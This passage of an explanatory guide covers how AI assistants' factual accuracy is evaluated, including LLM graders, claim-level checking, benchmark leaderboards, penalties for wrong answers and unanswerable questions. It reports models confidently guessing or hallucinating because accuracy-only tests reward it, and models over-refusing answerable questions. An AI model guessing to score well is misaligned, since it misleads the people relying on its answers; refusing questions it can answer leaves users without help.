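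The correction can also fail altogether. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) specifies that the detection rate must be higher than the false-alarm rate, because otherwise the grader is no better than guessing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on assistants that carry out transactions for customers, discusses a grader that flagged nothing in a batch. Only human grades, not a formula, can then show whether the assistant made no errors or the grader missed them.

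A more common mistake is to apply a grader's error rates on one system to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions. In biology, one grader's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 53 points on Qwen's answers but by only 18 points on Gemma's. Using the same error rates for both models in biology led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. These were poor graders, and the difference should be smaller for short answers with a clear reference, but a library that compares two assistants should still hand-check some answers from each.

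A grader that is stricter with one model than the other can distort a comparison between them. This qualifies the earlier point that comparing two models is easy because faults in a test affect both. In the mathematics part of Fiedler's study, the two models' true accuracy differed by 0.3 points, but one grader's raw marks put the less accurate model 4.6 points ahead.

### Checking long answers claim by claim

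A long answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so a single grade hides a lot. The alternative has three steps: split the answer into claims, find evidence for each claim, and judge each claim against its evidence. Suppose the library's assistant writes, "Reservations are free at the town branches. We hold each book for ten days and email you when it's ready." The result might be:

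| Claim | Evidence in the library's documents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reservations are free at the town branches | The fees page says so | Supported |
| The library holds a reserved book for ten days | The lending rules say seven days | Contradicted |
| The library emails the borrower when the book is ready | Nothing | No evidence |

The tester can report the share of supported claims, here one in three, or fail the whole answer because at least one claim lacks support. The two methods can give very different scores. If each claim in a ten-claim answer independently has a 97% chance of being supported, 97% of claims will pass but only 74% of answers will.

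FActScore established this method in 2023. It split model-written biographies into small claims and measured the share that had support. In 2024, SAFE extended the method to long answers on other subjects and had the grader search for evidence. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* notes that people had checked only samples of the decisions made by FActScore and SAFE.

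Each step can go wrong. If the splitting step shortens the first claim to "Reservations are free", it makes a true claim false, because two branches charge. If the search step finds the page about DVD loans instead of the lending rules, the grader cannot spot the ten-day error. The judging step can also misread the right passage.

Claim-by-claim checking also misses what an answer leaves out. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 100%, even if the borrower needed five. To catch omissions, a tester also has to check whether the answer includes each claim in the reference, as Resaro did for Singapore Airlines.

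### Supported but false, true but unsupported

An outdated page can support a false claim, as it could with "fourteen days" for DVDs. A claim can also be true but unsupported. For example, the assistant might correctly say that the car park behind the library is free in the evenings, even though the library's documents don't mention parking.

A grader that is given only the outdated page and the library's other documents will pass the DVD claim and fail the parking claim. A grader that searches the web could find the parking rules on the council's site. But if the outdated page is still online, this grader would probably also pass the DVD claim by mistake, because the library's own page is the obvious source.

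It helps to count "contradicted" and "no evidence" failures separately. A contradicted claim means that something is wrong with the assistant, the retrieval step or a document. When a claim has no evidence, the library may only need to add a page, for example about parking. The library can still decide to count both as failures.

### FACTS Grounding and the FACTS Leaderboard

FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) tests whether long answers stick to a document. Each of its 1,719 examples contains a document, an instruction to use only that document, and a request that needs a long answer, such as a summary or an explanation. The documents contain up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), roughly the length of a short book. People wrote the requests, on subjects such as finance, medicine and law. They avoided requests that call for creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge,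 so the test mostly measures how well models read and restate a text.

Two language models grade each answer as a whole, so one unsupported claim fails it, and the score is the average of their results. Using two graders is meant to limit the tendency of models to favour their own writing. The first version used three graders, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the second, from December 2025, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Google's and OpenAI's models took the top four places in the second version's first results. They may have been better, but there was no grader from a third company to confirm it.

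The same graders also fail answers that are too vague to address the request. A model asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could reply that the company "faced challenges" that affected its revenue. The document supports that statement, but the statement gives the user none of the reasons they asked for.

In those first results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. By March 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), GPT-5.2 was first with 76.2%.

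It would be natural to conclude that the best model adds something unsupported to about a quarter of its answers. The graders aren't good enough to justify that. Cheng and colleagues compared them with people on 320 answers, of which people considered 252 supported and 68 unsupported. The figures they report imply these counts:

| Grader | Unsupported answers caught | Supported answers wrongly flagged |
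|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |

GPT-5 agreed with people on 72% of the answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 76%. A grader that passed everything would have agreed on 79% without catching a single unsupported answer, so Cheng and colleagues were sensible to choose their graders by a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported answers. Even so, kappa works out at only about 0.3 for both graders.

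If these error rates held for every model, a model that never wrote an unsupported claim would score about 78%, barely above the current top score, and a model with an unsupported claim in every answer would score about 42%. But OpenAI's o3 scored 36%, so the rates can't hold for every model unless the check for unhelpful answers accounts for the difference. The rates are too uncertain to use for correcting the leaderboard, but they suggest that grading errors may limit the top scores as much as the models' own errors do.

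The FACTS Leaderboard averages this test with the closed-book test, the search test and a fourth test, which consists of questions about images. Google DeepMind announced 3,513 public examples in *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions, runs the tests and keeps the remaining examples private, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to those examples.

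The image test grades long answers against a list of facts that people wrote for each image, with some marked as essential. To pass, an answer must include all the essential facts and contradict nothing in the list, the image or common knowledge. One answer about a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it described the artist's black signature as white. The best model passed on only 47% of the questions.

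Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average in December 2025, at 68.8%, although three other models scored higher on sticking to documents. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 67.7%. That is lower than the top score three months earlier, so the two rankings may not be directly comparable. The library would do better to use the document-grounded score instead of the average, because its assistant won't need to identify murals or other images.

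### The cardiology guideline audit

Most studies that check answers claim by claim accept the grader's decisions, but in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (November 2026), people examined every claim that the grader rejected on its first pass.

The researchers wrote 160 questions, with help from a language model, about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). One hundred described a patient, based on published case reports, and the other 60 asked for a specific fact, such as a threshold for treatment. A practising internist approved all of the questions and corrected 40. The researchers also turned the guidelines into 627 records to serve as evidence, and checked the records by hand against the originals.

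GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, split the answer into claims. For each claim about the guidelines, a search step retrieved five passages, and GPT-4.1 mini graded the claim as supported, refuted or impossible to verify. The researchers ran the whole process three times with each of four ways of searching the records, for a total of 1,920 runs. The grader refuted 606 claims:

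| What the refuted claim turned out to be | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real hallucination, which contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| A grader error: the claim agreed with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source, and not contradicted by the records | 50 | 8% |
| Correct for a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

The second-to-last row contains real cases of claims that have a good source outside the documents. The grader labelled them refuted, but it should have labelled them impossible to verify.

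Many of the 606 were repeats of the same claim from another run or search method. Only 59 of the 160 distinct claims (37%) were real hallucinations, and most of those were near misses. The model got a number wrong in 42% of the 59. In 24% it got the strength or logic of a recommendation wrong, for example by writing that doctors should do something when the guideline says only that they should consider it. In 10% it cited a guideline for something the guideline doesn't contain.

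#### Errors that the grader missed

To find errors the grader had missed, the internist reviewed 100 claims that it had accepted, without seeing any grades. Five were wrong, including two from different answers that gave a threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. The researchers had oversampled claims that a second grader disputed. After adjusting for this, they estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

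The grader accepted 14,274 claims, so a miss rate of 3.2% implies that it missed about 452 errors. It caught 284, which is fewer than half of the total on this estimate, but the interval for missed errors is wide, from 95 to 963.

The researchers correctly conclude that trusting the grader would overstate the number of hallucinations detected by about a factor of two, but it would not double the estimated total error rate. The detected and missed errors add up to about 736, which is not far from the 606 flags, because false alarms happened to make up for most of the misses. An unaudited grader's overall score can therefore be roughly right even if most of its flags are wrong. But nobody can know that without an audit, and false alarms would no longer offset misses to the same extent with a different grader or a more accurate model.

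#### A second grader and repeated runs

A second grader, GPT-5.4, judged the 606 refuted claims and 300 supported ones using the same passages and instructions. The two graders agreed 74.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.505, which is usually described as moderate. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary claims, because this sample was difficult: the first grader had marked two thirds of the claims as refuted.

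GPT-5.4 confirmed 234 of the 284 real hallucinations. But it also refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the audit found the grader had flagged by mistake, so a second model's agreement isn't enough to confirm a flag. Its disagreement was more informative: 3 of the 11 accepted claims it disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89 that the internist checked. A hospital with little expert time could have its experts check the disputed claims first.

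A single run flagged only 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct hallucinations, depending on the search method, and three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. Some of the misses may not be the grader's fault, because GPT-5.4 seems to have written new answers for each run, and the grader couldn't flag a false claim that GPT-5.4 didn't repeat. The 59 include only hallucinations that the grader flagged at least once, so its real detection rate is lower than these percentages suggest.

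#### Using the grader to correct answers

The system also rewrote refuted claims, up to three times per answer. After the rewrites, the grader still marked 76 claims as refuted, of which 49 were real errors. Rewriting had introduced 17 of those errors. In some cases, the grader had marked a correct claim as refuted and the model had replaced it with a false one.

The researchers report that the process reduced hallucinated content by roughly a factor of ten, but they compare 284 claims before it with 32 answers after it. Counting claims both times, the number fell from 284 to 49, or by about a factor of six. Neither count includes the errors that the grader accepted.

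#### Limits of the audit

Only one internist reviewed the claims, so we don't know how often another would have disagreed. The internist confirmed all but 3 of the 62 claims that the researchers had provisionally labelled as real hallucinations, and moved those 3 to another category. The paper describes no similar review of the claims labelled as grader errors. The second grader's verdicts make it plausible that some of these were real hallucinations, in which case the original grader was better than the 47% figure suggests.

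The study covers four guidelines and uses only OpenAI models, both to answer and to grade. The main grader was a small, cheap model that was given only five short passages per claim. A stronger grader, or one given the whole guideline, might do much better. The 47% is therefore a poor estimate for other graders, and a library can't use it to correct its own score.

The library can reuse the method more easily than the numbers. Its staff could check every claim that the grader flags and a random sample of the claims it accepts, without seeing the grades. Checking the flagged claims would show what share are false alarms, and checking the sample would estimate what share of accepted claims are wrong. Staff need both checks, because reviewing only the flagged claims can lower the estimated error rate but never raise it.

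## Scoring right answers, wrong answers and refusals

After the grader marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted, the tester combines the three counts into a score. Testers disagree mainly about how to score a declined question, and their choice can change which of two models scores higher.

### Five scores from the same grades

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A answers every question and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40. In the formulas below, *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect answers, *d* the number of declined questions and *n* the total number of questions.

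| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *n* | 60% | 50% | A |
| Correct among attempted | *c* / (*c* + *i*) | 60% | 83% | B |
| F1 | 2 × accuracy × correct among attempted / (accuracy + correct among attempted) | 0.60 | 0.625 | B |
| Net score | 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *n* | 20 | 40 | B |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | *i* / (*i* + *d*) | 100% | 20% | B |

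Accuracy scores a declined question the same as a wrong answer. The "correct among attempted" score leaves out declined questions, so a model could get 100% by answering one easy question correctly and declining the rest.

Haas and colleagues use F1 for *SimpleQA Verified* because it combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower figure. It still rewards a lot of guessing. With *c* correct and *i* incorrect answers on a test of *n* questions, F1 equals 2*c* / (*n* + *c* + *i*), so one more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Model B would therefore gain from any guess with a better than 31% chance of being right. Since F1 can't exceed 1, a model can never raise its expected score by declining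 a question it has a better than even chance of answering correctly.

The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Jackson and colleagues use it as the main score for *AA-Omniscience*, where it runs from −100 to 100. They acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. In practice, every one of those models attempted at least 42% of the questions.

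Their hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model didn't get right, which makes it easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a newsletter article, defines it as wrong answers divided by all answers, and reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. On that definition, the model would have given 54 right answers and 88 wrong ones to every 100 questions. The 88% applies to the 46% of questions that it didn't get right, so it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives roughly the net score of 13 in the same article.

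Jackson and colleagues also have a fourth grade, for partly correct answers. For example, if the reference is 24.8, "25" is partly correct. Such an answer neither raises nor lowers the net score, but it counts in the denominator of the hallucination rate, so a model can lower that rate by rounding. Their grader also treats some hedged guesses as declining to answer. In one example from its instructions, the reply is an admission of ignorance followed by two suggested philosophers, one of whom is the right answer, and the correct grade is "not attempted". A stricter grader would penalise the same kind of reply if both names were wrong.

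Real models can swap ranks as A and B do. In Jackson and colleagues' first results, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting got 39% of the questions right and Claude 4.1 Opus got 36%. But GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81% implies that it got about 49% of the questions wrong, compared with about 31% for Claude. Claude had the best net score of any model, at 4.8, and GPT-5's works out at about −10.

It helps to publish the counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals alongside the main score, so that readers can calculate the other scores. The formulas assume that every question should be answered. When declining is the right response, as with the library's ski question, the grader should mark a refusal correct.

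### The argument that tests teach models to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that accuracy scores are one reason models make things up. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues' explanation has two stages. During pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, some errors are unavoidable because some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, for example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the model to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays, even if everything in the text is true.

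Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in those cases. The second part of the argument is that developers have little reason to do this while the main tests score both wrong answers and declined questions as zero. A guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, so a model gets the best expected score on such a test by never declining, however unsure it is. Search doesn't change this, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing.

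Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They conclude that the main tests have to change and that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much, because a model that does well on those but declines more often will still fall behind on all the others.

The arithmetic is right, but the claim about developers is harder to check because a survey of tests shows how testers grade answers, not how companies train models. There is some evidence that models respond to this kind of incentive. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added a reward for "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This makes the argument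 plausible, but it doesn't establish how much leaderboards influence the way companies train their models.

### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model a confidence threshold, *t*, and to score its answers accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, then

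expected score from answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile when this expected score is above zero. Multiplying through by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Both sides contain −*pt*, which cancels, leaving *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't match its formula.) A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. One that is 70% sure would lose 0.2 points on average, so it should decline.

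The threshold makes a large difference to the two invented models:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −40 |

The top row gives accuracy, and the row for 0.5 gives the net score. The models' ranking reverses at a threshold of 0.25, where a wrong answer loses a third of a point. At 0.9, even model B would have scored higher by declining every question. The table holds each model's answers fixed across thresholds, but a model that followed the instruction would decline more often as the threshold rose.

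School examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to state the threshold in each question's instructions, so that one model could in principle be best at every threshold by adjusting its caution. If the threshold isn't stated, developers could reasonably disagree about how cautious a model should be, and no imperfect model would be best under every penalty.

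Ideally, the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for general tests, because the harm depends on the application and the people using it. It is easier for the library, whose staff can weigh a late DVD against an extra question at the front desk. A threshold of 0.75 suits staff who think one wrong answer does as much harm as three right answers do good.

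### Objections to the penalty

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article that accompanied the paper, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Hallucinations are still avoidable, according to the article, because a model can decline when it is unsure. Better models will therefore still need to decline sometimes, although a model that gets 95% of questions right has far fewer occasions to guess than one that gets 40% right.

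Another complaint is that three grades (right, wrong and declined) are too few. If the DVD loan period is seven days, "eight days" and "fourteen days" are both wrong, but "eight days" does much less damage. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and also that a model can express doubt in many ways besides "I don't know", such as asking a question or leaving out a detail. They reply that three grades are still better than just right and wrong. That seems fair for short answers, but for a long answer with one mistake, the tester would do better to score each claim.

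Penalties also magnify faults in the test. When a faulty reference or a careless grader causes a right answer to be marked wrong, the model loses the point it earned and receives the penalty too. The total loss is 1/(1 − *t*) points, which is 4 points at a threshold of 0.75 and 10 points at 0.9. If 3% of the references are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97 without penalties, 88 at a threshold of 0.75 and 70 at 0.9. Anyone who uses a high threshold should therefore check the answers marked wrong by hand before publishing the score.

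#### Whether models follow the threshold

The proposal also depends on models responding to the number, and small models mostly don't. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models on short factual questions. The models were small by current standards, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Moon used an equivalent form of the rule in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and declining *t*.

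At a threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. Changing the threshold had almost no effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but the share of questions they declined fell by 0.8 points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it.

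Models largely ignored the threshold even when Moon told them how likely they were to be right, so an inability to judge this for themselves can't be the whole explanation. Each model saw one of its own answers, was told that it had, for example, an 80% chance of being correct, and then had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

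Larger models seem to do better, but still poorly. According to Moon, a 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' work found that four leading models all declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, each scored lower than it would have by declining every question. Moon also cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

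Models might learn to follow the rule if developers trained them on it. Moon tried this with one small model, which did not consistently follow thresholds it had not been trained on. A variant trained on four thresholds instead of two declined more often as the threshold rose, but it still broke the rule too often to pass Moon's test.

A separate program can apply the threshold instead. It prompts the model to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, corrects that estimate using questions with known answers, and withholds the answer if the corrected estimate is below the threshold. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers given. In Moon's experiment, this worked clearly better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. But when Moon based the correction on one set of questions and applied it to another, it did worse than the "I abstain" line at 0.75. A library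 that tried this would need to base the correction on questions like those its borrowers ask.

The penalty still works as a way of scoring despite these results, because a model that ignores the threshold gets a low score, as it should if wrong answers do serious harm. But the results make it less likely, at least for now, that one model could be best at every threshold. A tester also can't infer from frequent declining that a model is estimating its chance of being right, since it may only be responding to the words "I abstain". Running the test at two or more thresholds would help to tell which it is doing.

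### Epoch AI's instruction to guess

On 27 August 2026 the research group Epoch AI took the opposite approach and began telling models to guess. It runs *SimpleQA Verified* itself and reports plain accuracy, which it finds easier to interpret than F1. It now adds an instruction to every question that opens with "This is a guessing game, not a test", states that wrong answers carry no penalty and asks for a single best guess. Epoch AI chose the wording, on the advice of Generality Labs, after trying nine candidates and the bare question on 12 models. It also withdrew all its earlier scores.

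This was because models differed widely in how often they declined. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the 1,000 questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. A model that declines 82% of the questions can't have an accuracy above 18%, even if it could have answered all of them correctly. Across the models that Epoch AI retested, the instruction cut the average refusal rate from 15% to under 1%.

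In Kalai and colleagues' terms, the instruction states a confidence threshold of zero. They suggest very similar wording for tests that don't penalize wrong answers, so they and Epoch AI agree at least that testers should tell the model how they will score it. The size of the drop also fits Moon's finding that models respond strongly to wording.

With the instruction to guess, the test measures how many of the answers a model can produce. Luck probably adds little to the score, because most of the answers are names, dates, numbers and places, which are hard to get right by chance. This makes the test better for comparing how much models know, but it no longer measures how often they mislead people who ask an ordinary question. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 usually admitted that it didn't know, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always answered. The new scores deliberately remove that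 difference. It would also be odd to call the wrong answers hallucinations, since the tester asked for guesses.

Testers can check whether a model was right to decline by running the same questions twice, once with declining allowed and once with instructions to guess. Suppose model B, when told to guess, gets 10 of its 40 declined questions right and 30 wrong. Its totals are then 60 right and 40 wrong, the same as model A's. The two could be one model under different instructions, in which case A's lead in accuracy doesn't reflect greater knowledge. B's guesses were right 25% of the time, so declining was the better choice at any threshold above 0.25. If B had got 36 of the 40 right, it would have been declining many questions it could answer correctly.

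### Reading the current AA-Omniscience results

The instructions in *AA-Omniscience* say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but they don't state the penalty. In Artificial Analysis's current results for version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. When Jackson and colleagues first published the test in 2025, its questions were easier overall and the best net score was 4.8, so models have improved very quickly.

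Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4% each. Fable 5.2's rate can be estimated from its other two scores. If 79% of its answers were right and its net score was 67, then about 12% were wrong. It didn't get 21% of the questions right, so its hallucination rate is 12 divided by 21, or about 57%. Because both published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

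Figures for two earlier models confirm that this kind of calculation works. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the accuracy and hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on the old version of the test, and reported that their net scores were level. The last two rows here come from those figures:

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
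| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| Net score | 43.4 | 43.4 |

Fable 5.1's hallucination rate rose by 9 points, although it gave fewer than 2 extra wrong answers per 100 questions and nearly 2 extra right ones. The rate rose partly because it is calculated only over questions the model didn't answer correctly, and a more accurate model has fewer of those. If a model learned the answers to questions it used to decline and changed in no other way, its hallucination rate would rise even though it made no new mistakes.

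Fable 5.2's hallucination rate of 57% and Gemini 4's rate of 4% can both be good results. The top three net scores in the current table all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, and the third is 64, so Gemini 4 scored no more than that. With a hallucination rate of 4%, it can't have got more than about 66% of the questions right or more than about 4% wrong. Fable 5.2 therefore gives many more right answers than the Gemini models, but also far more wrong ones.

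Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon got 60% of the questions right, and so about 1.6% wrong. Fable 5.2 would then be the better choice if the harm from one wrong answer were less than the good from about 1.8 right ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.65. A researcher who checks every answer might prefer Fable. A borrower who won't check any is probably safer with Gemini, provided that someone at the front desk can handle the questions it declines.

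A model can have a low hallucination rate because it knows very little and declines almost everything else. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third in the current table with a rate of 8%. The even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' earlier question set, at 1%. Hallucination rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model unless accuracy is considered too.

The Fable entries also describe more than one model, because another Claude model may answer when a safety filter flags a question. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis found that this happened in about 8% of tasks when it ran Fable 5 through all its tests, mostly on scientific questions, including some from *AA-Omniscience*. The combined result is the right measure for a customer who will use the same arrangement, but it doesn't measure Fable's knowledge alone.

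#### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a similar pattern from the company's own tests. On the public *AA-Omniscience* questions, without search, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 0.57, or 57 on the leaderboard's scale, was slightly below Mythos 5's, though within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model's at the time.

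Whether that is progress again depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If right and wrong answers increased by about the same number, Mythos 5.1 is better for someone who sets the threshold below 0.5 and worse for someone who sets it higher. The net score can't distinguish between the two models because it fixes the threshold at 0.5.

Anthropic's 57 is also well above Fable 5.1's leaderboard score of 43, although the underlying model is the same. The choice of questions probably explains little of the gap, since Jackson and colleagues selected the public questions to give much the same results as the full set. Anthropic used no "partly correct" grade, but this probably matters little too, since only about 2% of Fable 5.1's leaderboard answers received that grade. The lighter safeguards on Mythos could account for some of the gap, as could differences in the instructions or the grader. A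 customer comparing companies is therefore better off using scores from a single tester than comparing Anthropic's 57 with a rival's leaderboard score.

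## Questions the system should decline

Declining ranks second best under the scores in the last section because every question on those tests has an answer. Real users also ask questions that a system can't properly answer and should decline. Researchers usually call these questions "unanswerable", although the word covers several problems.

### Reasons to decline

The library's assistant has at least five reasons not to give a plain answer:

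| Reason | Question | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| The documents don't contain the answer | "Do you lend skis?" | "I can't find anything about skis in the library's information. The front desk will know." |
| The topic is outside the assistant's role | "Can you check my tax return?" | "I can only help with the library. The tax office has a helpline." |
| Nobody can know | "Who will win next year's Booker Prize?" | "Nobody knows yet." |
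| The question is too vague | "How long can I keep it?" | "Is it a book or a DVD?" |
| Something is missing | "How much is the fine in the letter I attached?", with no attachment | "I can't see an attachment. Could you send it again?" |

The responses differ because the borrowers need different things next. Someone who forgot an attachment only has to attach it, and a trip to the front desk would waste their time. The reference answer should specify the kind of response, not just "declines", because otherwise an assistant that sent everyone to the front desk would pass all five questions.

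*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) builds this into the grading. Its framework, UAEval4RAG, generates unanswerable requests for any set of documents and has separate criteria for each of six kinds of request. When a request is too vague, the system may refuse, ask for details or give an answer that covers the possibilities. When someone asks a text-only system for a photo, it must explain that it can't handle photos. For the vague library question, covering the possibilities may be the best option, since "21 days for a book, 7 for a DVD" saves the borrower another message.

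Other tests use different categories. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes matters of opinion and questions about events after a model's training. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) includes documents that contradict themselves and questions that need a different level of detail than the documents give. Peng and colleagues also count harmful requests, which are a separate matter because the system should withhold the answer even though it may well know it. All three include false premises, the subject of the next section. Because the tests' contents differ so much, their refusal rates aren't comparable.

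### Hard cases

Some questions can be answered only in part. Suppose a borrower asks, "Can I renew online, and will you remind me before the book is due?", and the documents cover renewals but not reminders. The assistant should answer the first half and decline the second. A grader limited to "answered" or "declined" can't record both. Kirichenko and colleagues' definition of declining includes responses that answer only some parts of a question, so their grader could accept this reply without checking whether the part about renewals was true. The library can avoid this by giving the question two references, one for each half.

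A reply can also decline and then answer anyway: "I can't find anything about skis, but you can probably keep them for seven days." *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, has a separate "hedge" category for such replies. The library should probably mark them wrong, because the borrower will remember the seven-day figure.

It is harder to decide when the assistant should answer from common knowledge. The library's documents don't mention who wrote *Middlemarch*, but nearly any model can correctly name George Eliot, and refusing to tell a borrower would be silly. Most people would also guess that the library closes on Christmas Day, but a wrong guess could send someone on a wasted journey. One workable rule is to require a document for facts about the library but not for general facts. The library has to put whatever rule it chooses in the assistant's instructions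 before anyone writes the reference answers.

Results can change greatly depending on whether models may use their own knowledge. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) let models use both the retrieved pages and their own knowledge in *DeclineCraft*, a test about the video game *Minecraft*. When they tried *RefusalBench*'s instructions, which restrict a model to the supplied text, models declined many of the answerable questions. Some of those refusals may simply have followed the instructions, and it would be unfair to blame the models for those.

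### Building questions that have no answer

Two early tests are now mostly of historical interest. SQuAD 2.0 (2018) included questions that the accompanying passage didn't answer, and CLINC150 (2019) mixed requests an assistant could handle with ones it couldn't.

**Removing the supporting passage.** Kirichenko and colleagues copied existing mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question, including the numbers needed to solve them. They kept the originals as answerable counterparts. The library could delete the loan periods from a copy of its document store and then ask how long DVDs can be borrowed. This fails if another document in the copy, such as a leaflet, still gives the loan period.

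**Altering an answerable question or its document.** *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) matches unanswerable questions with similar answerable ones. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Georgia is both a country and an American state, while "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" has one answer. The set has 1,188 questions, half of them answerable.

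Muhamed and colleagues used language models to introduce faults into questions or their documents, following 176 recipes. Each kind of fault came in three strengths. A competent model should answer despite the fault at the lowest strength and decline at the other two. Strong models had answered all the original questions correctly, so a failure on an altered version was probably due to the alteration.

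The library could ask about an invented product, such as a "Lumina reading lamp." This question is easy to check because no document will mention the lamp. But if the assistant replies "We don't have one," the grader has to mark a true statement wrong, because the assistant had no way of knowing it was true.

Asking about real things that the documents omit avoids this awkwardness. Peng and colleagues used facts from recent news that the document collection didn't yet contain. Thakur and colleagues gave models wiki pages from before 31 March 2025 and asked about things that the wiki documented only later. The library could do the same by loading February's documents and asking about a service that began in March.

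**Choosing near and distant topics.** For a library whose documents cover books and DVDs, skis are a distant topic and audiobooks on CD are a near one. If the documents give no loan period for audiobooks, "How long can I keep an audiobook?" is a near miss that the system should decline.

#### Why near misses are harder

A search for skis finds nothing useful, so the assistant has little to build an answer from, but a search for audiobooks finds the loan periods for books and DVDs, either of which could pass for the answer. A test with only distant topics therefore measures whether the assistant can detect a change of subject, which is much easier than detecting that one fact is missing.

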